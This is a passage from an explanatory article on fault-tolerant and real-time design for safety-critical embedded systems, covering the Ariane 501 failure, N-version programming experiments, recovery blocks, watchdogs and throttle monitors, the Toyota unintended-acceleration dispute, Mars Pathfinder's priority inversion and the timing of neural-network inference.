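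The specification required a unit to stop its processor after any such error. The spare stopped first and the active unit one 72-millisecond cycle later, so the main computer had nothing to switch to. The active unit then sent diagnostic data. The main computer interpreted this as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, broke up and destroyed itself.

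The routine aligned the unit before launch and wasn't needed in flight. On Ariane 4, it had kept running for a while afterwards so that the crew could restart an interrupted countdown quickly. Engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of error but protected only four, partly to limit the load on the processor and partly because they believed the other three could not grow too large.

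Stopping the processor makes sense after a random hardware fault, because a spare can take over from the broken unit. The board traced the decision to stop it to a culture of "only addressing random hardware failures". In this case, the rule shut down two healthy units, which the board suggested could have kept providing their best estimates of the rocket's attitude. The corrective measures in ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off and no longer shutting down the processor when it detects a fault.

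A Heterogeneous Duplex might have saved the rocket if the second team had protected the conversion or used a larger number format. But both teams would have worked from the same specification, which left out Ariane 5's trajectory and required the shutdown.

### N-version programming

N-version programming applies voting to software mistakes. *N* independently written versions of a program run in parallel on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority result. The idea dates from 1978, according to the Shape of Code blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

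The success of redundant hardware suggests running multiple versions of software, but the analogy is loose. Hardware parts wear out more or less independently. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in different versions may not be independent, and that the benefit of extra versions depends on how independent those faults are.

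John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared their results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

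The individual versions were very good. Six never failed, and the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence at the 99% confidence level. The result was about 100 standard deviations from the expected value, far more than that level required.

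About half of the 45 faults involved two or more versions. The common faults that had been analysed all involved versions from both universities, so shared background doesn't explain the overlap well. Some mistakes were easy to make. Four versions compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases when the computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a line by looking for an angle of zero, forgetting that 180 degrees also means a line.

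The experiment has limits. The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year of work experience, but the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the paper. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had misdescribed it, and said that they had examined only whether versions fail independently.

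### Why independent teams make the same mistakes

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation in 1985. They assumed that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input *x*. The average failure probability of one version is the mean of θ over all inputs, E[θ]. If two teams work without any contact, the probability that both versions fail on the same randomly chosen input is

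E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. Var(θ) measures how much difficulty varies between inputs and can't be negative. Two versions therefore fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each version fails on a hard input with probability 0.1, and no version fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 0.1% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on one input in a million, but here they do so on one in 10,000. This happens even though the teams haven't copied from each other, because one version's failure is evidence that the input is hard, and the other version fails on 10% of hard inputs.

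Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that have to use different methods. Each method then has its own difficulty function, and a covariance, Cov(θ_A, θ_B), replaces the variance. It can be negative if inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. In the throttle, one version might calculate the opening from a formula and another look it up in a table. Requiring different methods is therefore more promising than just keeping the teams apart, though nothing in the model guarantees that the hard inputs will differ.

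### Does software diversity still pay?

The 1986 data also support the case for diversity. An average single version failed 702 times in a million tests. Calculated from the published counts and averaged over all possible groups of three versions, two or more versions failed together, defeating a majority vote, about 37 times in a million. Voting would therefore have made failures about 19 times rarer, whereas full independence would have reduced them to about one in a million. The remaining share, 37 out of 702, happens to match a β of about 5%.

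The 37 may be slightly pessimistic, because two versions can fail in different ways, and the voter can then detect the lack of a majority. Knight and Leveson wrote that their result did not mean that N-version programming never works. A project might still reach its reliability target with more versions, if it predicted reliability with a model that includes joint failures. But they advised against using the method in life-critical systems until there was more evidence.

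A factor of 19 is a substantial gain, but the manufacturer could instead spend the money for the extra versions on better tests or a clearer specification for a single version. The experiment didn't compare these options. Voting would also have been unnecessary if someone could have identified one of the six perfect versions in advance.

Multiplying the members' failure rates to get a rate for the group would also be wrong, because it assumes that the members fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical systems require. At such rates, even one failure could take many thousands of years of testing to appear.

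Knight and Leveson describe practical systems that used diverse programs for a more modest purpose, to detect an error and then go to a safe state. In the Airbus A310, two different programs on different microprocessors controlled the slats and flaps, the movable parts of the wing that give extra lift at low speed. If the programs' outputs differed by more than a set amount for a set time, the system disconnected, and backup procedures let the crew land safely. On railway lines around Gothenburg, signals turned red when two programs disagreed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, and each could miss an error only when both of its programs made the same mistake.

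Cost used to be the main obstacle to diversity, but language models now write programs cheaply, and The Shape of Code reports that people have begun to experiment with many programs written from one specification. These programs are not necessarily independent. If a single model writes all of them, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did. Neural networks trained on similar data raise the same concern.

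### Recovery blocks

N-version programming needs a processor for every version. A recovery block needs only one, because it runs the versions in turn.

1. The program saves its current state and runs the first version.
2. An acceptance test checks whether the result is reasonable.
3. If the result passes, the system uses it.
4. If it fails, the program restores the saved state and runs the next version.
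5. If no version passes, the system reports a failure and goes to its safe state.

For the brake, the test might check that the calculated force is within the possible range and doesn't rise while the driver is releasing the pedal. The actuators must wait for the test result, because restoring the program's memory can't undo a skid. In the worst case, all the versions and tests have to run one after another before the deadline.

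A good acceptance test is difficult to write because it should catch nearly every wrong result, yet be simple enough to have hardly any faults of its own. The test can fail by accepting a wrong result, which Armoush calls a false positive, or by rejecting a correct one, which Armoush calls a false negative. Engineers who think of a positive as an alarm would swap the two terms.

Suppose each of three versions is wrong on 1% of inputs, and the test rejects correct results on 5%. If the test wrongly rejects all three versions on the same inputs, the recovery block has no answer on at least 5% of inputs, and the brake would be more reliable with any single version. Armoush designed the Recovery Block with Backup Voting pattern for this case. It stores each rejected result and, if the test rejects them all, votes on them. The system uses the majority result if there is one and otherwise goes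 to its safe state.

He simulated the effect of each kind of wrong verdict using three versions that each failed on 10% of inputs. He varied the rate of one kind from 0 to 10% while holding the other at 5%. The simulation also included Acceptance Voting, which runs all the versions in parallel and votes only on the results that pass the test. With a single test for all versions, the effects were as follows.

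| Pattern | More correct results rejected | More wrong results accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery Block | Much less reliable, equally safe | Less reliable and less safe |
| Recovery Block with Backup Voting | Slightly less reliable, slightly less safe | Less reliable and less safe, to the same degree as a plain recovery block |
| Acceptance Voting | Much less reliable, very slightly less safe | Less reliable, but with the smallest loss of safety |

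A plain recovery block is no less safe when its acceptance test rejects correct results, because the worst outcome is a needless stop. But a wrong result that passes the test goes straight to the actuators. In Acceptance Voting, such a result must still win the vote, so that pattern loses the least safety.

When each version had its own test, the differences between the patterns shrank, because one faulty test could no longer reject every result. N-version programming, which has no test, improved safety the least. Armoush notes that it is still the natural choice where nobody can write a useful test.

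Backup voting rests on his argument that, when the test rejects every version's result, the test is more likely to be wrong than all the versions. This is plausible for a weak test. If three versions each failed independently on 0.1% of inputs, all three would fail together on only one input in a billion. With the hard inputs of the earlier example, they would fail together on one in 100,000. A test that wrongly rejects 5% of correct results is still far more likely to be wrong. If the test wrongly rejects only one correct result in 100,000, the odds are roughly even, and the vote could overrule a correct rejection if the versions had made the same mistake.

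Armoush considers the loss of safety negligible compared with the gain in reliability. That may be true of a brake, which has to produce some force and can't just shut down. A plain recovery block is the better choice for the throttle, which can close, because closing it needlessly is much less dangerous than applying an opening that the test has rejected three times.

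## How do monitors and watchdogs bring a system to a safe state?

The throttle needs only a monitor that detects the fault and cuts the motor current in time, not a second channel that can take over. The monitor can be much simpler than the function it checks, because recognising a dangerous throttle opening is easier than calculating the best one.

### Comparing the command with its effect

In the Monitor-Actuator pattern, the monitor receives the same command as the main channel and measures what the actuator does. In the throttle, the monitor reads the pedal and a separate sensor on the plate. If the driver requests an opening of 25% and the plate is at 40%, the monitor switches off the motor and the spring closes the plate. The monitor responds the same way whether a flipped bit, a programming mistake or a damaged motor drive opened the plate too far.

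The monitor needs its own switch in the throttle motor's power supply, because a crashed main computer would not respond to a request to close the throttle. If the throttle plate jams, the spring can't move it, so another remedy is needed, such as cutting off the fuel.

The comparison is difficult because the plate takes a moment to follow when a driver stamps on the pedal, so even a healthy throttle briefly shows a large difference. Armoush advises designers to allow for this lag and measurement errors, and to store recent readings so that the monitor can distinguish a brief disturbance from a lasting fault. Each allowance hides some real faults. The monitor also can't detect a wrong command if both channels receive it.

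A monitor can also break. The throttle still works, so the driver notices nothing, but the next fault in the main channel will go undetected. Armoush therefore recommends self-tests at power-on and during operation, or a regular exchange of messages between the channels, with a shutdown if a test fails. The interval between tests must be shorter than the monitor's mean time between failures, but this limit is far too lenient. If a monitor fails once in 100,000 hours on average and is tested only that often, it will be out of order about 37% of the time. Testing it before every one-hour trip reduces this to 0.0005%.

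The Sanity Check pattern has the same structure but uses cheaper sensors and a wide tolerance. It can ignore the plate's lag because it reacts only to gross errors. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), a study of Toyota's electronic throttle, describes a similar rough check in the 2005 Camry. If either of two pedal sensors indicates a released pedal while the engine is turning faster than 2,500 revolutions per minute, the system cuts the fuel. The check doesn't require a value for the correct throttle opening, and it works even if the plate is stuck. But it doesn't help if both sensors wrongly indicate a pressed pedal, or if the engine stays below the limit.

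### Checking data inside a single channel

The Protected Single Channel pattern adds checks to the main channel instead of adding a second channel. In its simplest form, it checks only the input data. For example, if a healthy pedal sensor always gives between 0.5 and 4.5 volts, a reading of 0 volts means a broken wire or a short circuit. A fuller version also measures the actuator's position and compares it with the command.

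The program can detect corruption in stored numbers by keeping two copies of each, one with every bit inverted. Suppose a damaged memory circuit turns the last bit of every stored number into a 1. Two ordinary copies would still match because both would change in the same way. With an inverted copy, the fault corrupts only one of the two, so the comparison fails.

This pattern is mainly useful against transient faults, because the program can often discard a bad reading and continue with the next one. Armoush calculates the relative improvement in both reliability and safety as

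RRI = RSI = C·P

where *P* is the fraction of faults that are transient and *C* is the fraction of those that the checks discover. If 80% of faults are transient and the checks discover 90% of them, the improvement is 72%.

The formula leaves out the benefit of detecting permanent faults. This makes it too pessimistic for the throttle, since the same checks can close the throttle when a bad reading persists. But if the checks run on the main processor, they stop when it does. They also miss an input that is wrong but plausible, such as a pedal sensor stuck at 30%.

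### Watchdogs

A watchdog is a timer that the program must restart regularly. If the throttle program has a 5-millisecond cycle, the watchdog might allow 8 milliseconds. A healthy program restarts the timer at the end of each cycle. If the timer runs out, the watchdog resets the processor or cuts the motor's power.

A reset can get a program running again after a brief disturbance has stopped it. If the fault is permanent, the program will soon stop again, so designers often count the resets and shut the system down after a few. The motor must also stay off while the processor restarts.

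The watchdog needs its own clock. Suppose it shares the processor's clock, and a fault halves the clock's speed. The program's cycle time doubles from 5 to 10 milliseconds, but the watchdog's timeout also doubles, from 8 to 16 milliseconds, so the watchdog doesn't react.

A simple watchdog accepts a signal at any time before the limit, while a windowed watchdog also rejects signals that arrive too early. A window of 4 to 6 milliseconds would detect a program that skipped most of its calculations and finished after 1 millisecond.

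Neither type detects a program that is stuck in a loop but restarts the timer on schedule. A challenge-response watchdog makes this fault much less likely to go undetected. Armoush describes a version that sends the processor a randomly chosen query, which determines the subprograms and tests it must run. Their results make up the answer, and the watchdog shuts the system down if the answer is wrong or late. A program that skips a required test can't give the right answer unless it has a stored copy, so Armoush recommends generating the expected keys during operation instead of keeping them in memory.

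| Fault in the throttle computer | Simple watchdog | Windowed watchdog | Challenge and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program stops | Detects it | Detects it | Detects it |
| The program skips steps and finishes too early | Misses it | Detects it | Detects it if the answer depends on a skipped step |
| A loop restarts the timer on schedule and does nothing else | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it |
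| The processor multiplies incorrectly | Misses it | Misses it | Detects it if a test uses multiplication |
| A design mistake gives the wrong opening on time | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

Coverage also depends on where the program restarts the watchdog. An operating system divides the work into tasks, such as reading the pedal and calculating the throttle opening. A hardware timer can also start a short interrupt routine at fixed intervals, whatever the tasks are doing. If this routine restarts the watchdog, the watchdog may not trigger even though the throttle task has stopped. A better program restarts the watchdog only after every important task has reported that it has finished its work.

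### The Safety Executive

Cutting the current is enough to make the throttle safe, but a chemical reactor might need its feed valve closed, its cooling started and then a vent opened. The computer that has just failed can't be trusted to do all this in the right order, so the Safety Executive pattern gives the job to a separate component.

The safety executive receives shutdown signals from one or more watchdogs. It contains safety measures, such as closing a valve, and policies that specify their sequence. A coordinator carries out the policy for the fault. If the system cannot stop safely, the coordinator can switch to a backup controller instead. The main channel, the safety executive and any backup each need their own processor, memory and clock.

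If the backup can take over, the relative improvement in both reliability and safety equals the coverage of fault detection times the reliability of the executive times the reliability of the backup. With 90% coverage and an executive and backup that are each 99% reliable, the improvement is about 88%. Making either component perfect would add less than one percentage point. Detection is the weak part because the pattern relies on watchdogs and built-in tests for it.

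### Three-level monitoring in the E-Gas concept

The E-Gas concept is the 3-Level Safety Monitoring pattern from Armoush's catalogue. Levels 1 and 2 run on the main processor, and level 3 combines tests on that processor with a separate watchdog device.

1. Level 1 calculates the throttle opening. It takes into account the pedal, the cruise control, the engine's temperature and anything else that affects how the car should run.
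2. Level 2 makes a simpler calculation of what is permissible and compares it with level 1's command and the plate's measured position. If the difference is too large, it closes the throttle.
3. Level 3 checks whether the processor can still run level 2 correctly. The separate device sends queries, and the processor must run memory tests and other routines to answer them. If an answer is wrong or missing, the device cuts the motor's power itself.

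Level 2 can be simpler because it needs only an upper limit, not the opening that saves the most fuel or makes the engine run smoothly. But it must account for legitimate reasons to open the throttle without the pedal, such as cruise control, or it will raise false alarms.

Suppose a damaged circuit in the processor makes some multiplications come out too large. The driver presses the pedal lightly, and the throttle should open to 10%. Level 1 calculates 60%. Its range check accepts this value, because 60% is a normal opening when a driver wants to overtake. Level 2 should set a limit of 15%, but it uses the same multiplication circuit and gets 70%. The throttle plate is at 60%, which is below this limit, so level 2 accepts it too.

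The level 3 device then sends a query that requires a test multiplication. The processor returns a wrong answer, and the device cuts the motor's power through its own switch. The spring closes the throttle even though both programs on the processor would have left it open. If the damage had affected only a number that level 1 uses, level 2 would have calculated the correct limit and closed the throttle without level 3.

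The test can detect a fault only if it exercises the faulty part of the processor. If the damaged circuit fails only for large numbers and the test multiplies 3 by 4, level 3 will also miss the fault. Complete tests of the memory and processor take time, so engineers have to split them into pieces that run between control cycles.

Armoush gives the combined coverage as

C = C₂ + C₃ − C₂C₃

where C₂ is the coverage of level 2 and C₃ is the coverage of the watchdog and its tests for the faults that level 2 misses. If C₂ is 90% and C₃ is 60%, the total is 96%. C₃ can't simply come from the watchdog's data sheet, because the faults that level 2 misses are not a random sample. If most of them are processor faults, the tests may detect more than 60%. If most are mistakes in the shared specification, they will detect hardly any.

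### The time for detection and reaction

Electric motors can respond faster than a petrol engine's throttle, which leaves a monitor less time to act. Suppose an electric car has a fault-tolerant time interval of 100 milliseconds for unwanted acceleration. Its monitor compares the requested and actual motor force every 40 milliseconds, and switching off the motor takes 15 milliseconds.

In the worst case, the fault begins just after a check. The next check detects it 40 milliseconds later. If the monitor waits for *n* consecutive bad results, the total time is

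T = 40*n* + 15

One bad result gives 55 milliseconds, two give 95 and three give 135. The designer can therefore ask for two confirmations but not three.

The monitor makes 90,000 checks per hour. If electrical noise spoils one check in 10,000, a monitor that reacts to a single bad result will stop the car about nine times an hour. If the disturbances are independent, two consecutive bad results occur only about once in 1,100 hours. In a fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, a monitor that reacts to two consecutive bad results would still cause about 900 needless stops a day. Requiring a third would make such stops extremely rare, but the monitor would then react too late to prevent the hazard.

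Checking every 25 milliseconds would make room for a third confirmation, since 3 × 25 + 15 = 90. But the extra check helps less than it seems to, because a 30-millisecond disturbance can spoil two of the faster checks and only one of the slower ones. Checking more often also uses more processor time.

The original design has only 5 milliseconds to spare. A filter that smooths the sensor signal, the monitor's own calculation time or a late start could use this up, so the designer has to allow for the worst case of each. Tests that look for a broken monitor can take longer, because a broken monitor is dangerous only if the main function also develops a fault.

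### Splitting the integrity requirement

Developing hundreds of thousands of lines of control software to a high safety integrity level is expensive. ISO 26262 therefore lets engineers split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, a method it calls ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, or one at ASIL C and one at ASIL A. The designer can also assign the full ASIL D requirement to the monitor and develop the main function under ordinary quality management.

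This last option is most attractive for a throttle with a small monitor and a large control program, because engineers can apply the strictest methods to the part that closes the throttle and still change the rest of the software fairly cheaply. The split reduces the development requirements for each part, but the complete system must still meet the original target for random hardware failures.

The argument depends on independence. If one cause can open the throttle and disable the monitor, the monitor's high level gives no protection against that cause. Such causes can arise in several ways:

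- If the function and monitor read the same pedal sensor and it sticks at full throttle, both will treat full throttle as the driver's request.
- If they share memory without protection, a mistake in the control program can overwrite the monitor's limit. Hardware that blocks each program from writing to the other's memory prevents this.
- If they share a power supply, a voltage dip can make both miscalculate. A separate voltage detector can switch off the motor before this happens.
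- If both teams work from a specification that wrongly allows the cruise control to accelerate after the driver brakes, the monitor will accept the acceleration as correct.

Shared causes of failure limit how effective a monitor can be, just as they do for redundant channels. Suppose the throttle develops dangerous faults at a rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, and 5% of them also disable the monitor. At least 5 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour remain however good the monitor is otherwise, which is five times the limit for ASIL D.

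In E-Gas, levels 1 and 2 share a processor by design. This sharing is acceptable only for the processor faults that level 3's tests can detect. An engineer who claims that the two programs are independent therefore has to show how each shared part can fail and what detects each failure.

### The dispute over Toyota's throttle software

Toyota introduced its electronic throttle in the Camry for the 2002 model year. After reports of cars that accelerated by themselves, the US road safety agency NHTSA asked NASA to investigate whether the electronics could be responsible. Of the 426,911 complaints the agency had received about all makes between 2000 and 2010, experts classified 9,698 as unintended acceleration, including 3,054 about Toyotas. NASA found that such complaints rose with publicity but did not rise consistently when models switched to the electronic throttle.

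The 2005 Camry used several of the patterns described above. Its main processor controlled the throttle, and a second processor checked it and could disconnect the throttle motor. Each processor had a watchdog and its own clock, and the two exchanged messages to show that they were working. The fuel cut could also limit the engine's speed.

Both processors depended on the second processor's converter, which turned the pedal signal's voltages into numbers before the signal reached the main processor. A fault in the converter could therefore affect both, although the system had diagnostic checks for errors in these circuits.

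NASA identified two hypothetical ways to open the throttle wide without leaving a diagnostic code. In one, two electrical faults in the pedal sensors would imitate a pressed pedal. The team found one such fault in a pedal from a complainant's car, where a tin whisker, a hair-thin metal crystal, had connected the two sensor outputs. A specific second fault could, in theory, have caused unintended acceleration. However, both faults had to have precise electrical values, and warranty records did not show the diagnostic codes expected if such faults were common.

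The other scenario was a software malfunction in the main processor. The malfunction would have to open the throttle while the processor still controlled fuel and ignition correctly, restarted its watchdog and exchanged normal messages with the second processor. The team spent about four months analysing more than 280,000 lines of software and found no path that led to such a malfunction.

In a US Department of Transportation release, NASA engineer Michael Kirsch said that the team had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood went further, saying, "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas" (quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*). NASA's report doesn't support such certainty. It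 concludes that the electronics were not shown to be a likely cause, but adds that the lack of proof "does not vindicate the system". Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a critic of the investigation, complained that NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to determine how the two agencies reached their conclusions.

The watchdog became a central issue in *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 trial in Oklahoma over a fatal crash of a 2005 Camry. Michael Barr, an embedded-software expert who had examined the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a timer interrupt routine restarted the watchdog, so the watchdog could fail to detect that an important task had stopped. According to Barr, one flipped bit in the operating system's data could stop the task that calculated the throttle opening and also ran some of the fail-safe checks. He also testified that the main processor's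 memory lacked the error correction that NASA had listed among the car's protections.

Barr testified that the processor could keep restarting the watchdog after the throttle task had died, which is one way to meet one of the conditions in NASA's software scenario. His testimony is also a serious criticism of the design apart from that scenario. A watchdog that doesn't depend on the throttle task can't provide good evidence that the task is running, and a check inside a task can't respond once that task has stopped.

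But a weakness in the watchdog doesn't show what caused the crash. Barr could not point to a recorded bit flip in the car, and Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. NASA also attributes some such events to pedal mistakes but could not estimate how many. The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation, and the parties settled before the jury decided on punitive damages. A civil jury has to decide which explanation is more likely, whereas NASA was looking for a fault it could demonstrate.

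The 2005 Camry could not record the state of its software before an event, so a dead task would have left no trace after the driver switched off the engine. The US government said it was considering requiring all passenger vehicles to have event recorders and a brake override, which closes the throttle when the driver brakes. An override could help against a software fault only if it ran outside the failed task, and it would not help a driver who pressed the accelerator by mistake.

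## How do real-time patterns keep deadlines, and does neural-network inference fit them?

Real-time patterns are meant to keep programs on time by fixing in advance how they share a processor, memory and data, whereas a watchdog reacts only after a program has run late. To check that programs will meet their deadlines, engineers need each program's worst-case execution time. This is hard to find for neural-network inference, which means running a trained network on new input.

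As an example, take a car in which one processor runs three tasks. Each must finish before it is due to start again.

| Task | Worst-case execution time | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Control the throttle motor | 1 ms | 4 ms |
| Compare the plate's position with the command | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Estimate the engine's torque | 3 ms | 12 ms |

### Fixed timetables

A cyclic executive is a small program that runs the tasks on a fixed timetable. *The Cyclic Executive Model and Ada* (Baker and Shaw, 1988) describes how to build one. The timetable repeats after the lowest common multiple of the tasks' periods, here 12 ms. It consists of frames, usually of equal length, and a hardware timer marks the start of each. Frames of 4 ms suit the three tasks.

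| Frame | Tasks | Time used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 ms | Throttle, comparison | 3 ms |
| 4 to 8 ms | Throttle, torque | 4 ms |
| 8 to 12 ms | Throttle, comparison | 3 ms |

The tasks always run in the same order, so an engineer can check every deadline by analysis before the system runs. Tasks that share data can't interfere with each other, because each one finishes before the next starts. But the timetable is inflexible. A task that is too long for one frame has to be split, usually by hand, and adding a task may require a new timetable.

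The second frame is full, so it would overrun if the torque estimate took 3.1 ms. After an overrun, most systems abandon the unfinished work and start the next frame, but some finish the work later in the background or delay the next frame. Programs commonly log overruns and may start a recovery routine after several in a row. Baker and Shaw warned that estimates of execution time were at best approximate and often too optimistic. Davis (2013) notes in *A Review of Fixed Priority and EDF Scheduling* that many safety-critical systems, such as aircraft flight controls, still use fixed timetables.

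Kopetz and Bauer, in *The Time-Triggered Architecture*, extend the idea to a network of computers. The computers synchronize their clocks, and each sends messages only in its own time slots. An independent device called a guardian stores the timetable and blocks a computer that transmits at the wrong time. Without guardians, one faulty computer could flood the network and block messages to a car's brakes. A research project with DaimlerChrysler had demonstrated the design in a brake-by-wire car by 1997.

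In this architecture, a measurement is valid only for a limited time. A pedestrian's position that is correct when the camera takes the picture can be useless 100 ms later, because a car travelling at 30 metres per second has moved 3 metres. The design therefore relies on each computer finishing its calculations within a known worst-case time.

### Fixed priorities and response times

Most commercial real-time operating systems use fixed priorities instead of a timetable. The system always runs the highest-priority task that is ready, interrupting a lower-priority one if necessary. In 1973, Liu and Layland showed that for independent periodic tasks whose deadlines equal their periods, the best fixed order gives higher priority to tasks with shorter periods.

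They also found a quick test. *n* such tasks always meet their deadlines if their total share of the processor's time is at most

n(2^(1/n) − 1)

This is 78% for three tasks and approaches 69% as the number of tasks grows. The three tasks in the car use 1/4 + 2/6 + 3/12, or 83%, of the processor's time, so they fail the test. But the test is only sufficient, so tasks that fail it may still meet their deadlines.

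Response-time analysis gives an exact answer. If every task can start as soon as it is due, the equation in Davis's review becomes

R_i = C_i + B_i + Σ ⌈R_i / T_j⌉·C_j

R_i is the longest time from when task *i* is due to start until it finishes, and C_i is its worst-case execution time. B_i is the longest time it may have to wait for a lower-priority task to release shared data. The sum covers all tasks *j* with higher priority. ⌈R_i / T_j⌉ is the number of times task *j* can interrupt task *i*, rounded up to a whole number.

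R_i appears on both sides, so engineers start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the result stops changing. For the torque estimate, with no waiting for shared data, the first guess is its own 3 ms:

- 3 + 1·1 + 1·2 = 6
- 3 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 7
- 3 + 2·1 + 2·2 = 9
- 3 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 10
- 3 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 10

The estimate finishes within 10 ms, 2 ms before its deadline.

Now suppose a neural network replaces the formula for the torque. It also takes 3 ms when it runs undisturbed, but 6 ms when other programs compete for the memory. Starting from 6, the calculation gives

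- 6 + 2·1 + 1·2 = 10
- 6 + 3·1 + 2·2 = 13

This already exceeds the 12 ms deadline. The other two tasks take 3 ms and 4 ms of every 12 ms, which leaves at most 5 ms for inference.

The throttle task still meets its deadline because it can interrupt the network at any time. Fixed priorities therefore protect important tasks from a less important one that runs late, unless the important tasks have to wait for a resource that the late one holds.

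### Priority inversion and the Mars Pathfinder

Tasks that share data use a lock, so that one task can't read a value while another is halfway through changing it. Suppose the torque task locks a table of engine data, and the throttle task interrupts it and needs the same table. The throttle task must wait. If the comparison task then becomes ready, it interrupts the torque task, and the throttle task has to wait for both, even though the comparison task doesn't use the table. This is called priority inversion, and with enough medium-priority tasks the wait can become arbitrarily long.

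In 1997, the computer on NASA's Pathfinder lander repeatedly reset itself on Mars. Reeves (1997), who led the spacecraft's software team, explains the cause in *What really happened on Mars?* The computer exchanged data with its instruments in 125 ms cycles. A scheduling task with very high priority prepared each cycle, and a distribution task with slightly lower priority passed on the data. A weather task with much lower priority received some of that data.

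1. The weather task took a lock inside the operating system, which it needed to wait for new messages.
2. Several tasks of medium priority interrupted it before it had released the lock.
3. The distribution task woke up and tried to send the latest weather data. This required the same lock, so it had to wait.
4. The medium-priority tasks carried on, and the weather task still couldn't run and release the lock.
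5. The scheduling task woke up to prepare the next cycle, found that the distribution task had not finished, and reset the computer.

The reset kept the data the lander had already collected but delayed the rest of the day's activities until the next day. Like a watchdog's reset, it did not remove the cause.

Reeves reports in *Priority Inversion* that the team reproduced the fault on Earth in less than 18 hours, using a recording tool still in the flight software. The engineers fixed it by turning on priority inheritance, a lock option that the operating system's maker had left off by default for speed. The setting applied to every lock of that kind, so they checked for side effects before sending the change to Mars.

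The team had seen the problem before landing but could not repeat it. It occurred only when the lander was collecting weather data and the medium-priority tasks were very busy. Tests before launch had covered the team's best-case data rates, but the rates on Mars were higher. A timing test covers only the loads someone thought to try, and this limitation matters even more for inference.

### Priority inheritance and priority ceilings

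Sha, Rajkumar and Lehoczky had analysed the remedy seven years earlier in *Priority Inheritance Protocols* (1990). According to Jones and Reeves (1997), all three were in the audience when the Pathfinder story was told at a conference, and the other attendees cheered them.

Under priority inheritance, a task that holds a lock runs at the priority of the highest-priority task waiting for that lock. The weather task would have run at the distribution task's priority, so the medium-priority tasks could not have interrupted it. After releasing the lock, it would have returned to its normal priority.

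Two tasks can still each hold a lock that the other needs, and both wait forever. An important task may also still have to wait several times in succession. If three less important tasks each hold, for 0.5 ms, a different lock that the throttle task needs, the throttle task can lose 1.5 ms.

The priority ceiling protocol solves both problems. Each lock has a ceiling, which is the highest priority of any task that uses it. A task may take a lock only if its priority is higher than the ceilings of all locks that other tasks currently hold. This sometimes makes a task wait for a free lock, but it rules out the endless wait and limits the delay to one locked section. In the example, the throttle task would lose at most 0.5 ms, which an engineer could enter as B_i in the response-time equation. Davis reports that OSEK and AUTOSAR, two operating-system standards used in cars, have adopted a related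 protocol with the same limit.

### Static memory and partitions

A program that requests memory while running may have to wait for an unpredictable time. The request may also fail even when enough memory is free in total, because the free space is split into pieces that are too small. Safety-critical programs therefore often use static memory allocation, reserving all their memory at the start. They can't run out later, but the designer has to know the most memory each task will ever need.

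Partitioning protects programs from each other by giving each one its own region of memory and its own time slots. The hardware blocks writes outside that region, and a timer ends each slot whether or not the program has finished. Aircraft computers use this pattern, and the avionics standard for it is ARINC 653.

Suppose the torque network gets slots that add up to 5 ms in every 12 ms. If it needs 6 ms, its estimate will be late, but the throttle task will still start on time. However, the slots divide only the processor's time. On a chip with several cores, programs running at the same time usually share the connection to main memory and often a cache (a small, fast store for recently used data). A program on one core can therefore slow down a program on another without breaking any of the partition's rules.

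### What makes inference predictable, and what doesn't

A network of fixed size is in some ways an ideal real-time program, because it does the same amount of computation for every input. For example, the first layer of an image network might use 3 × 3 filters to turn a 224 × 224 image with three colour channels into 32 feature maps of 112 × 112 numbers. This always takes 112 × 112 × 32 × 27, or about 10.8 million, multiplications, whether the image shows an empty road or a crowded crossing. With one byte per number, the layer's input and output need about 0.55 megabytes. An engineer can add up the multiplications and memory for every layer and allocate all the memory statically. Ordinary programs with loops of varying length are much harder to analyse.

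But the number of operations predicts inference time poorly. Lee, Choi and Park (2026), in *Hidden Costs for Inference with Deep Network on Embedded System Devices*, compared ten image classifiers on an embedded device and found that counting multiplications and additions leaves out other time-consuming work on the data between layers. *DVFS-Aware DNN Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports only a weak correlation between operations and time on two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Xavier NX and the Jetson Orin Nano. These measurements used a fixed clock frequency. In normal use, many chips also lower their clock to save power or avoid overheating, so the same network can run slower on a hot day. A designer can prevent this by fixing the clock at a speed that the cooling can always sustain.

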